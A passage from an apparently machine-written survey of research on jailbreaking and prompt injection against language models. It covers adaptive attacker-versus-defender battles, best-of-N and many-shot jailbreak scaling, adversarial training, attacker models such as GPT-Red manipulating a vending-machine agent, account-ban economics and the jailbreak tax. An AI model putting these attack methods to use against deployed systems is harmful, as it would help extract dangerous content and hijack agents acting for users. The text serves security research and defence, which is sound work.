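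*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) comes closest to separating the effect of adapting an attack from the effect of repeated attempts. Its benchmark, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, has 21 scenarios in which a model does a routine task while handling text from an attacker. In one, the model decides which papers a conference should accept, and the attacker wants it to accept a paper with low scores. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 battles of up to 15 rounds. The attacker could see its earlier attempts and the replies, but the defender started every round with no memory of the previous ones.

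| Rounds allowed | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

The percentages are shares of battles that the attacker won against each defender. They were still rising when the battles ended. More attempts would raise the success rate even for an attacker who learned nothing, so Jain and colleagues ran a separate comparison on three scenarios. They gave all attackers 15 attempts, but let only half of them see what had happened before. Attackers with that history won 13 of 36 battles, and attackers without it won none. (Two of the 13 are debatable, because the defender approved code that the attacker had already repaired.)

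Wallace and colleagues gave an attacker model the same number of queries either as independent attempts or as a sequence in which it could learn from each reply. The sequence worked better, and its advantage grew with the number of queries. This is the clearest evidence that adaptation helps attackers even without extra queries. OpenAI found a similar effect with a different set of tasks.

However, Jain and colleagues had revised their scenarios so that attacks could succeed over several rounds. The rise from almost nothing to between 8% and 17% therefore partly reflects which scenarios they kept. The comparison between attackers with and without history is less affected, since both faced the same scenarios, but it may still exaggerate how much adaptation helps in other settings.

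They also replayed 62 successful attack sequences unchanged. The sequences worked again in 67% of trials against the model they had originally worked on, but in only 12% against the other two. A static test made of attacks on other models can therefore miss most of a model's weaknesses. The models had different weaknesses. In the first set of battles, Opus revealed a previous user's password in 9 of 15, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini each did so in one. Gemini accepted the low-scoring paper in 8 of 15, and the other two never did.

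In another test on three scenarios, with Opus attacking, the attacker's success rate fell from 57% to 31% when the defender could see the earlier rounds. An attacker can avoid this by opening a new session for each attempt, which is one reason to monitor accounts as well as individual conversations.

A battle lasted about seven minutes on average, and the attackers succeeded roughly once per hour of running time. Jain and colleagues didn't record what they paid for the models. Their attackers sometimes refused to write an attack, so people or models without refusal training might have done better.

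### Training against an attacker that learns

The training-based defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had mostly learned from attacks prepared in advance. In image recognition, adversarial training worked better when an attacker searched for new weaknesses throughout the training. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) tried this with language models in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* by training an attacker and a defender together.

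Each step starts with a plain request, either harmful or harmless. The attacker rewrites it in two ways, and the defender gives two answers to each rewrite. A third model, the judge, picks the better answer to each rewrite and then the rewrite that served the attacker better. The attacker and defender both learn from these choices. In one version of the method, they do so by the direct preference optimisation described earlier, but with new pairs at every step.

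Paulus and colleagues reward the attacker when the defender helps with a harmful request or declines a harmless one. They don't let the attacker win every time the defender loses, because it could then succeed by making the defender write gibberish. The defender gets the opposite rewards, and its best answer to a harmful request is a "deflection", which offers safe information on a related subject. The attacker never wins with a rewrite that changes the meaning of the original request.

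The researchers trained two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, for up to 48 hours on 16 powerful GPUs. They then ran new attacks directly on the trained models, using harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. Two of the attacks, PAIR and TAP, are black-box methods in which a model rewrites a request after seeing the target's answers. A third, GCG, needs white-box access. The researchers also used the attacker trained in the game, which had ten tries per request. The table gives the share of requests on which each attack worked.

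| Attack | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 7.2% | 42.5% | 9.1% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 10.0% | 49.0% | 12.8% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 25.3% | 42.8% | 24.4% |
| Attacker from the game | 55.6% | 11.3% | 34.4% | 9.7% |

This is a large improvement, and it held when the researchers ran attacks from scratch on the finished model. But substantial weaknesses remained. GCG still worked on about a quarter of the requests, probably because it produces unreadable text and the attacker in the game wrote only readable prompts. Paulus and colleagues deliberately excluded unreadable attacks and suggest that a separate filter could catch them. Some old, readable jailbreaks also kept working. On one fixed collection, the success rate against Llama fell only from 49.3% to 42.0%.

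Llama also became more reluctant to help with harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Its compliance with such requests fell from 98.8% to 69.9% on one test, though it rose slightly on another. Qwen's compliance on the first test fell only from 100% to 94.4%. Part of Llama's improvement may have come from refusing more requests, whether or not they were harmful.

Training the attacker seems to have helped, but not on every test. Fixed jailbreaks worked on 16.6% of one set of requests to Qwen when the attacker had learned only to write in the right format, compared with 8.5% after the full game. On HarmBench's fixed jailbreaks, the rates were nearly equal, at 5.1% and 4.7%.

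Paulus and colleagues ran PAIR, TAP and GCG with default settings. Nasr and colleagues criticise this kind of test because general-purpose attacks on a modest budget tend to make defences look stronger than they are. PAIR and TAP respond to the target's answers, so the results are better evidence than those from a fixed list of prompts. But Paulus and colleagues did not study the trained model and design an attack for it, as Nasr and colleagues did for the twelve defences they tested.

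OpenAI has used a related method on its commercial models. *GPT-Red* describes an attacker that trains against many defender models at once, using about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs. The attacker can change only one tool result or a small set of files, and has a limited number of queries. It sometimes has access to a full record of the defender's work and the defender's token probabilities, which is more than most real attackers would have. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, which Wallace and colleagues call the company's most robust model against prompt injection up to that point.

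Earlier versions of GPT-Red had helped to train each production model since GPT-5.2, but GPT-Red still reliably broke every model up to GPT-5.5. Training against one attacker therefore didn't protect those models from a stronger one, and GPT-5.6 may have the same problem when a stronger attacker appears. Wallace and colleagues hope to keep pace by training better attackers and defenders in turn, but call robustness "far from solved".

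Resistance to prompt injection may not extend to jailbreaks, since GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the biological jailbreaks in OpenAI's static test of Astra.

### Whether the attackers had too much help

Some designers of defences object that adaptive tests give attackers more than they would have in practice. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method against prompt injection, claims robustness only to static attacks. It argues that adaptive attackers have "an additional capability" and test "a distinct question". *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) argues that real attackers pay for each query and risk detection if they keep sending suspicious ones, so it limits attacks of the same type to equal numbers of queries. It also restricts every attacker to a single message and black-box access.

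Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers some extra help. The search attack received the filters' confidence scores, the attacks on RPO and Circuit Breakers used token probabilities, and one version of the attack on MELON had full knowledge of the defence. Nobody banned the attackers' accounts. They say they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. Following Kerckhoffs, they assume that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power. They accept that a defence can rely on an attack requiring too much computation, as encryption does, but they don't think a defence qualifies if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day.

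For prompt injection, the evidence supports them. Many of the successful searches took only a few dozen queries, and people in the contest succeeded without seeing scores or knowing which defence they faced. An attacker who plans to plant text on a web page can also test it first on their own copy of the agent, where the victim's account restrictions don't apply.

The objection has more force for jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues attacked only two jailbreak defences, using token probabilities both times, and the contest included no jailbreak defences. Someone trying to jailbreak a commercial assistant usually has to send harmful requests to the company that is watching for them. The experiments therefore refute a claim that Circuit Breakers stops attackers in general, but not a developer's narrower claim that jailbreaking its whole system takes months of work.

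One successful attack disproves a robustness claim only if the attacker stayed within the access and budget the claim allows. The claim in *RAISED* covers only static attackers, so an adaptive attack can't disprove it. But real attackers can adapt, and a reader may mistake such a claim for a broader one.

A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. *RAISED* tried an adaptive attack, but against most of the models and defences it never had even a partial success to learn from. The researchers rightly say that this isn't evidence of robustness. Such a failure can be misleading. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, attackers without history won none of their 36 battles, while attackers with history won more than a third of theirs in the same scenarios. Nasr and colleagues accept that their own methods have the same limit, and say that an evaluation can at best fail to show that a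 defence is broken.

Many designers still don't test their defences against adaptive attacks. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026) reviews three recent defences for agents that browse the web. One team had hardened its defence against adaptive text attacks, another had tested a single fixed instruction aimed at its defence, and the third hadn't considered tailored attacks.

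We also can't tell from these experiments what resources a real attacker would need. The contest's prizes were $500 per challenge, but that figure excludes the time of hundreds of participants, most of whom won nothing. Query counts exclude the expertise needed to set up the search and the accounts an attacker might lose. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a robustness-testing toolkit, notes that researchers often compare attacks that had different budgets, because text has no natural equivalent of the limit on how far an attacker may alter an image. The toolkit records the number of queries and the time taken, and it separates finding an attack from using it. This distinction matters most for universal jailbreaks, because other attackers can copy them.

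## Experiments that vary how much the attacker can spend

A developer who aims to make jailbreaks "very expensive" needs to know how an attacker's chances grow with more resources. Jain and colleagues gave their attackers 15 rounds, and the success rates were still rising at the end. Other researchers have allowed thousands of attempts or much longer prompts to measure this growth.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of the others. All *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

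1 − (1 − p)^n

If the chance *p* that an attempt succeeds is 0.1%, 1,000 attempts give the attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and 5,000 give more than 99%. Safety training that halves *p* only doubles the number of attempts the attacker needs.

Real attempts aren't independent. If a model always gives the same reply to the same text, sending that text 1,000 times is no better than sending it once. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a success rate over many attempts is meaningful only if the attempts differ, either because the attacker varies the request at random or because the model or its defences respond at random. Jain and colleagues found that an attacker who learns from each reply can do better than the formula predicts. Requests also differ in difficulty. If half of all requests have a 0.2% chance per attempt and the other half never work, the average is still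 0.1%, but 1,000 attempts at each request succeed on only 43% of requests, and no number of attempts can raise that above 50%.

According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan found that strong prompt injections succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the formula would give 38% for ten attempts, which is roughly right, and 99% for 100, which is far too high.

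The setting can matter more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that injections against the next version, Opus 4.6, never worked in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. With 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model on an outside prompt injection benchmark. None of these figures measures refusal, because the attacker in a prompt injection isn't the user.

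### Thousands of attempts at one request

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured how the success rate of jailbreaks changes over a much larger range of attempts. They sent each of 159 harmful requests up to 10,000 times, with small random changes to the text, and checked the apparent successes by hand. The attack needs only black-box access and no skill at writing jailbreaks.

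Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when each was asked once in plain words. The attack succeeded on 41% of them within 100 attempts and on 78% within 10,000. On GPT-4o, it succeeded on 50% within 100 attempts, at a cost of $9, and on 89% within 10,000. These percentages are now out of date, but researchers still disagree about how the success rate rises with the number of attempts.

Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to the first 7,200 attempts:

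−log S = a · N^(−b)

Here S is the share of requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds, and *a* and *b* are constants for each model. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, −log S was 0.89 at 100 attempts and 0.25 at 10,000, so it roughly halved with each tenfold increase in attempts. If every request had been equally difficult, the 41% success rate at 100 attempts would have risen to more than 99% at 1,000.

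Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used the same data to explain the slower growth. For a single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, as in the formula for independent attempts. The average success rate across requests rises more slowly because a few requests have a tiny chance of success per attempt. A made-up example with three requests shows the effect.

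| Attempts | Request with a 10% chance | Request with a 1% chance | Request with a 0.01% chance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 1% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 10% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% |

After 1,000 attempts, any further successes come from the hardest requests. Llama 3 8B didn't follow the power law. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to a lack of such requests, since the attack worked on all 159 requests within the budget.

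An attacker usually wants particular answers, so the average success rate across requests can mislead. Hughes and colleagues found that much the same requests were hard to get answered by most models. The average overstates the risk if those requests are the most dangerous ones and understates it if they are the mildest.

The attack also doesn't produce a reusable technique. When Hughes and colleagues resent prompts that had worked, the models gave harmful answers only about 30% of the time. Someone who needs answers to 200 requests has to run a new search for each one, whereas a universal jailbreak would work for all of them.

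### Predicting beyond the tested range

Making 10,000 attempts at every request takes a lot of computation, so researchers try to predict the result from smaller tests. Hughes and colleagues fitted their power law to 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. The predictions were consistently too low for the models that did worst.

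Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predicted the result of 1,000 attempts from 100, using GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. They estimated how the chance of success per attempt varies across requests, including chances too small to show up in 100 attempts, and their predictions were off by 1.7 points on average. The obvious method, which puts each request's success rate in the first 100 attempts into the formula for independent attempts, was off by 12.0 points on average, and its predictions were never too high. If a request has a 0.5% chance of success per attempt, there is a 61% chance that all 100 attempts fail. The obvious method then predicts that 1,000 attempts would fail too, although at least one would almost certainly succeed.

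The best attack also depended on the budget. With one attempt per request, text from a specially trained attacker model worked better on GPT-4.1-mini than random changes did. By 15 attempts the random changes were ahead, and at 1,000 they succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained attacker. A test with one attempt per request would therefore have ranked the two attacks in the wrong order for an attacker who can make many attempts.

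Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that no fixed power law describes how the share of requests that withstand an attack falls as the number of attempts, N, grows. If that share is proportional to N^(−b), making ten times as many attempts leaves 79% of the requests that had withstood the attack so far unbroken when *b* is 0.1, and 1% when *b* is 2. In tests on small open-weight models, Biroli found that *b* rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after hundreds. A power law fitted to the first 100 attempts therefore gave poor predictions for 10,000, and because *b* rises, such a fit will tend to underestimate the attacker.

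Another group had reported that success speeds up even more after many attempts. Biroli attributes this to the small number of test requests. Once only the hardest of 400 requests remains, the curve follows the exponential for that request. These experiments mostly added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which requires white-box access, so they don't show what the curve looks like for a large commercial system.

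Mistakes in judging the answers also matter more as the number of attempts grows. If a judge model wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless answers, it has a 63% chance of reporting at least one success over 1,000 attempts, even if the target never gives a harmful answer. In a blind check of answers from one of Biroli's models, people agreed with one judge on only 14% of the answers it had flagged as harmful, and with another on 79%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that repeating requests unchanged seemed to succeed on 100% of them when the test only looked for refusal phrases, but on 50% when a judge model scored the answers and about 42% in an informal manual review.

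Such curves help compare defences at the same budget and show how much an attacker would gain from another 1,000 attempts. Beyond the tested range, the success rate depends on requests so hard that nobody has yet seen an attempt succeed. Each curve also describes one attack on one version of a model, and a better attack can shift the whole curve. Hughes and colleagues needed about 6,000 attempts to succeed on 74% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with their random changes alone, but only 274 when they added a second technique, many-shot jailbreaking.

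### Longer prompts

In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker's budget is the length of the prompt. The attacker fills it with example exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful requests, and the model tends to continue the pattern. Anil and colleagues identified this weakness in 2024, according to *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), and found another power law, in which the negative logarithm of the probability of a harmful answer falls as a power of the number of examples. The 2025 paper found the same relationship in Llama 3.1 8B.

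Suppose the probability of a harmful answer is 2% with 16 examples, and quadrupling the number of examples halves the negative logarithm of that probability. The probability is then about 14% with 64 examples, 38% with 256 and 61% with 1,024. It grows much more slowly than in Wolf and colleagues' proof, where each new sentence multiplies the odds of bad behaviour by a constant.

Longer prompts don't help the attacker against every model. *PANDAS* (2025) found that adding examples brought no consistent improvement against models with about 8 billion parameters, possibly because these models make poor use of very long prompts. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 100 examples without any random changes worked on only 6.3% of Hughes and colleagues' requests. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) proposes a defence that adds one fixed example of safe behaviour and requires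 no retraining.

### Average success and any success

A model can resist nearly every attempt and still give harmful answers to nearly every request if an attacker tries each request many times. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports both the average success rate per attempt and the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeded. Fu and colleagues trained five open-weight reasoning models with up to 8 billion parameters. During training, each model wrote its own answers and learned to match the token probabilities of a frozen copy of itself that had been given a safety instruction. They compared this method with ThinkSafe, an earlier method that trains a model on a fixed set of answers it wrote beforehand.

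The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B on 159 harmful requests. In each cell, the first figure is the average per attempt and the second is the share of requests on which at least one attempt worked.

| Attack | Before extra training | ThinkSafe | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written jailbreaks | 31.5% / 100% | 1.4% / 90.6% | 0.7% / 61.6% |
| Prefilling | 13.0% / 21.4% | 0.2% / 0.6% | 0% / 0% |
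| Persuasive rewriting | 11.0% / 39.0% | 1.5% / 14.5% | 1.0% / 8.8% |
| PAIR | 29.8% / 39.0% | 8.6% / 13.8% | 12.8% / 15.7% |

ThinkSafe had reduced the average success rate of the human-written jailbreaks to almost zero. But an attacker who tried all of them, which takes persistence but no skill, would still have succeeded on nine requests in ten. The new method lowered the average by only another 0.7 percentage points, but it protected many more requests against every jailbreak in the collection. On the other four models, more than 96% of requests were still vulnerable to at least one human-written jailbreak after the new training.

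The new training helped most against prefilling, which succeeded on at most 7.5% of requests to any of the five models. Fu and colleagues explain that their method concentrates on the first few tokens of an answer. The training helped much less against PAIR. On three of the five models, PAIR succeeded more often against the new method than against ThinkSafe, and it still worked on between 16% and 46% of requests. Fu and colleagues call all four attacks adaptive, but only PAIR uses the target's replies to guide its search.

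### More time for the model to reason

Developers can also use more compute themselves, for instance by letting a model reason for longer before it answers. OpenAI tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini without training them against the attacks. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that in many of the tests, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer.

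Longer reasoning worked best on tasks with clear rules. In one set of tasks, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker could write anything. On these problems, longer reasoning helped against many-shot attacks and against an attacker model that learned from up to 25 attempts. It also kept the model from following most instructions hidden in web pages, and improved resistance to a fixed collection of 35 known jailbreaks.

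Forty human red-teamers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the middle three and 22.6 at the highest. The extra reasoning roughly doubled the attempts they needed but didn't stop them. A developer that applies it to everyone also uses more compute on every harmless request.

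Longer reasoning made little difference when an attacker model could reword requests for harmful help, and the attacker consistently succeeded within a few attempts. Zaremba and colleagues blame the scoring, because the attacker often removed the harmful intent and got general information that OpenAI's policy allowed. That is a fair defence of the model's refusals, but it means the test can't show whether longer reasoning prevents misuse of information that has both good and bad uses. Another attack, which persuaded the model to reason less, worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Developers can watch for unusually short reasoning as a sign of this attack.

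Later tests on other models found a similar pattern. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) varied the reasoning length of 12 open-weight models from 100 to 16,000 tokens in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* With longer reasoning, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of injected instructions to ignoring about 75%. But refusals of plainly harmful requests barely changed. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused around 70% however long it reasoned.

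Wu and colleagues also found that longer reasoning is a weakness if attackers can read it. Every extra token is another chance to write something harmful, so the risk grows with length, as it does with repeated attempts. When they checked the reasoning instead of the final answer for harmful content, robustness to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% as the reasoning grew longer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commonly hide the reasoning, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all of it.

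*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning improves robustness most in models that are already robust, and that it helps more when the attack resembles the model's training data. This suggests that extra reasoning can strengthen good safety training but can't replace it.

### What bans add to the bill

All these experiments count attempts, tokens or computing, and leave out the accounts that a real attacker might lose. Suppose an attack needs 1,000 attempts at 5 cents each, or $50 in total. If the developer flags every attempt and closes a $20 account after every ten, the attacker needs 100 accounts, and the bill becomes $2,050. In general, the cost is

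n · (c + f · A / k)

where *n* is the number of attempts, *c* is the price of each, *f* is the share that the developer flags, A is the price of an account, and *k* is the number of flagged attempts that leads to a ban.

| Situation | Accounts lost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| No bans | 0 | $50 |
| Every attempt flagged, accounts cost $20 | 100 | $2,050 |
| One attempt in ten flagged, accounts cost $20 | 10 | $250 |
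| Every attempt flagged, accounts cost 10 cents | 100 | $60 |

In the second row, the attacker spends nearly all the money on accounts, so halving the price of an attempt would save only $25. Bans can therefore keep an attack expensive even as AI gets cheaper. But this works only if new accounts are scarce. If the attacker can buy them in bulk for 10 cents each, bans add only $10 to the bill.

A strict limit on accounts protects a model better than a high price per account. If identity checks hold each attacker to three accounts, and every attempt is flagged, the attacker gets 30 attempts, or 10 per account. At a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, the attacker has about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once, however much money they have. The limit protects much less against someone who first perfects a jailbreak on a downloaded model and uses the monitored accounts only for the finished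 version.

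## Experiments that vary how capable the models are

Counting attempts leaves out how good each attempt is. A skilled red-teamer may need ten attempts where random changes to a prompt need thousands. Skilled red-teamers are scarce, but AI models can now do some of their work. A more capable target may also be better at recognising an attack, so it isn't obvious whether attackers or defenders gain as models improve.

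### Stronger attackers and stronger targets

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairings of an attacker model with a target model. The 29 targets ranged from a Llama model with about a billion parameters to closed reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3. The attackers were open-weight models retrained on about 1,500 harmful examples so that they wouldn't refuse to take part.

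Each attacker worked through 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, using PAIR, TAP and two similar black-box methods. It had up to 25 attempts per request with each method, and a request counted as a success if any attempt worked. The researchers measured a model's capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from physics to philosophy.

Averaged over all the targets, an attacker's success rate rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. More capable targets were harder to break, and success fell quickly once the target's score passed the attacker's. Panfilov and colleagues therefore define the *capability gap* as

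gap = log( a / (1 − a) ) − log( t / (1 − t) )

where *a* and *t* are the exam scores of the attacker and the target, written as fractions. The gap is zero when the two are equal and negative when the target is stronger. In the median fit across targets, the success rate S follows

log( S / (1 − S) ) = 1.73 · gap − 0.79

Panfilov and colleagues use this line to forecast a human red-teamer's success, assigning the human a fixed exam score of 89.8%. The table shows the line's predictions for four targets.

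| Target's exam score | Gap | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.79 | 64% |
| 85% | 0.44 | 49% |
| 89.8% | 0 | 31% |
| 95% | −0.77 | 11% |

The paper concludes that human red-teamers will become less effective as models improve. But its forecast treats a person as a model with a fixed capability score. The paper acknowledges that people learn from each jailbreak they find and try it on other requests. They can also get help from AI.

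When attackers use one AI model to break another, the important comparison is between the best model they can download and the model they are attacking. If downloadable and closed models improve at the same rate, the gap between the newest of each stays the same. But a model that stays in service for a year will then face attackers whose models are a year more advanced than those available at its release. Panfilov and colleagues advise developers to retest their deployed models whenever somebody releases a much stronger open-weight model.

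Four early Llama models didn't fit the curve, because they resisted attackers far more capable than themselves. Panfilov and colleagues suspect the models' safety training was the reason. The Llama 2 models were prone to refusing harmless requests, and Meta seems to have used adversarial training on the smallest Llama 3 model. Later Llama models fit the curve again. So heavy safety training can probably protect a weak model from a strong attacker, though it sometimes makes the model less useful, and forecasts based on capability alone won't account for this protection.

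It is also unclear which capabilities make a good attacker. Attackers' success correlated most strongly with exam scores in subjects such as psychology, health and philosophy, so Panfilov and colleagues suggested that persuasion matters more than technical knowledge. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a November 2026 test against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, instead links success to skill at exploiting software flaws, but it concerns prompt injection, where persuasion may help less. Capable models tend to do well on every benchmark, so both results may simply reflect general capability.

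### Reasoning models as attackers

Panfilov and colleagues' attackers followed methods that researchers had designed in some detail. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) gave four reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B) written instructions and left them to plan and hold the conversations themselves. For each of 70 harmful requests, every attacker had one ten-turn conversation with each of nine target models. Three judge models scored every reply from 0 to 5, where 5 meant detailed instructions that a layperson could follow.

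The headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests got a top score in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target, so an attacker with one model and one target would do worse. The table shows how much the result depended on the target. For each target, it gives the share of requests for which at least one of the four attackers got a top score.

| Target | Share of requests |
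|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4% |
| GPT-4o | 61.4% |
| o4-mini | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.9% |

The conversations made a large difference. When Hagendorff and colleagues put the requests to the targets directly, even DeepSeek-V3 gave top-scoring answers to only 4.3% of them. They also tried DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before it answers, as an attacker on some of the requests. It got a top score in only four of 900 replies, and they conclude that reasoning is essential.

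That conclusion seems too strong. The experiment included only one attacker without reasoning, and its average harm score was 0.89, higher than the 0.55 for Qwen3 235B, which does reason. Qwen3 235B often revealed its plan to the target, or got confused about its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. It succeeded on 12.9% of requests against all nine targets combined, compared with 90% for DeepSeek-R1.

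The attackers also needed human help at the start. A brief order to jailbreak the target didn't seem to work, so the researchers wrote longer instructions and improved them through extensive pretesting. They had to do this only once, and anyone with a copy of the instructions could then run thousands of conversations without knowing how to write a jailbreak.

This undermines the assumption that skilled attack labour is scarce. Expertise still matters for finding new methods, and an attacker still needs a capable model that will comply with requests to help, such as a retrained open-weight model.

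Hagendorff and colleagues tested one defence, which added a fixed instruction to every message telling the target to refuse if the conversation had turned harmful. When DeepSeek-R1 attacked using ten of the requests, only five of 900 messages led to a top-scoring answer. This is encouraging, but the researchers didn't revise the attacker's instructions to deal with the defence or measure how often it would make the target refuse harmless requests.

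### Attackers trained for the job

A general exam score may underestimate how well a model can attack if it was trained specifically to do so. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, later updated) describes trained attackers with only a billion parameters that succeeded against much larger models. These attackers are an exception to the capability-gap rule, and Panfilov and colleagues accept that their framework may not capture such cases.

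However, trained attackers can generalise poorly. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B as an attacker. The model's average success rate rose from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goals it had practised, but only from 21% to 29% on new ones. Panfilov and colleagues also note that attackers trained against one model often do poorly against newer models.

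OpenAI's GPT-Red had far more training and generalised better. Wallace and colleagues trained it from GPT-5.5 and compared it with human red-teamers on scenarios from a public prompt injection contest. Without special training or access to the target, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans. It did better when it could query the target, and GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

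GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. The test shows that an AI attacker can succeed against a working system without knowing everything about the system's design, though an outsider might not have had such a good simulation.

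A model like GPT-Red can substitute for rare attacking skill, but few attackers could afford to build one, because training GPT-Red took so much computing. That expense protects developers until somebody steals such a model or releases a comparable one.

### What a jailbroken model can still do

A jailbreak that gets an answer may also make the answer worse. Researchers call this loss the *jailbreak tax* and usually measure it as

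loss = (accuracy without the jailbreak − accuracy with it) / accuracy without it

For example, if a model normally gets 60% of questions right but only 40% when jailbroken, it has lost a third of its accuracy.

Early results suggested that jailbreaking a model could make its answers much less accurate. In 2025, Nikolić and colleagues tested eight attacks on versions of Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, using maths and biology questions. The loss of accuracy ranged from almost nothing to more than 90%, and was largest for attacks that reword the request, such as PAIR and TAP. Panfilov and colleagues used both PAIR and TAP, so some of the successes they counted may have been of little use to an attacker.

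*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller losses in newer models. The Anthropic researchers applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked real safeguards. The models answered harmless multiple-choice questions, mainly about biology, because nobody could safely publish a test of weapons knowledge. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

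| Model | Average share of accuracy lost | Average drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 33.1% | 20.4 |
| Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking | 7.7% | 7.1 |

Nineteen of the jailbreaks disguised the request with a cipher, which weaker models often failed to decode. Stronger models could decode it and still had enough ability left to answer. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking did better on every benchmark than Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak. So even if a jailbreak makes the best model less capable, an attacker can still get more help from it than from a weaker model.

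Capability explains only part of the contrast with the earlier work. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates, which mostly preserve the original question, and didn't retest the rewording methods that had caused the largest losses. The trend within their study is better evidence, since every Claude model faced the same jailbreaks. But only the model with the lowest figure got extra thinking.

Performance still fell more on harder tasks. The loss averaged 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that require a lot of reasoning, and 12.0% on a biology test that mostly requires recall. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost an average of 40% on a task it had to carry out as an agent. A jailbroken model may therefore do much worse on a long project than these multiple-choice scores suggest.

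Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers, and those that do usually make the model noticeably worse. The exception was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated black-box attack. On 25 harmful biology requests, it evaded the classifiers 92% to 100% of the time on each of three protected models. In a separate test on the harmless questions, it reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a well-resourced attacker can evade deployed filters and keep nearly all the model's ability. They advise developers not to rely on the jailbreak tax, the loss of ability that jailbreaks cause, in a safety case.

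The advice is sound, since a single attack with almost no tax makes the assumption unsafe. The evasion figures are less conclusive about the whole system because they count every exchange the classifier didn't block, which may include some where the model itself refused.

### Falling prices and the attacker's bill

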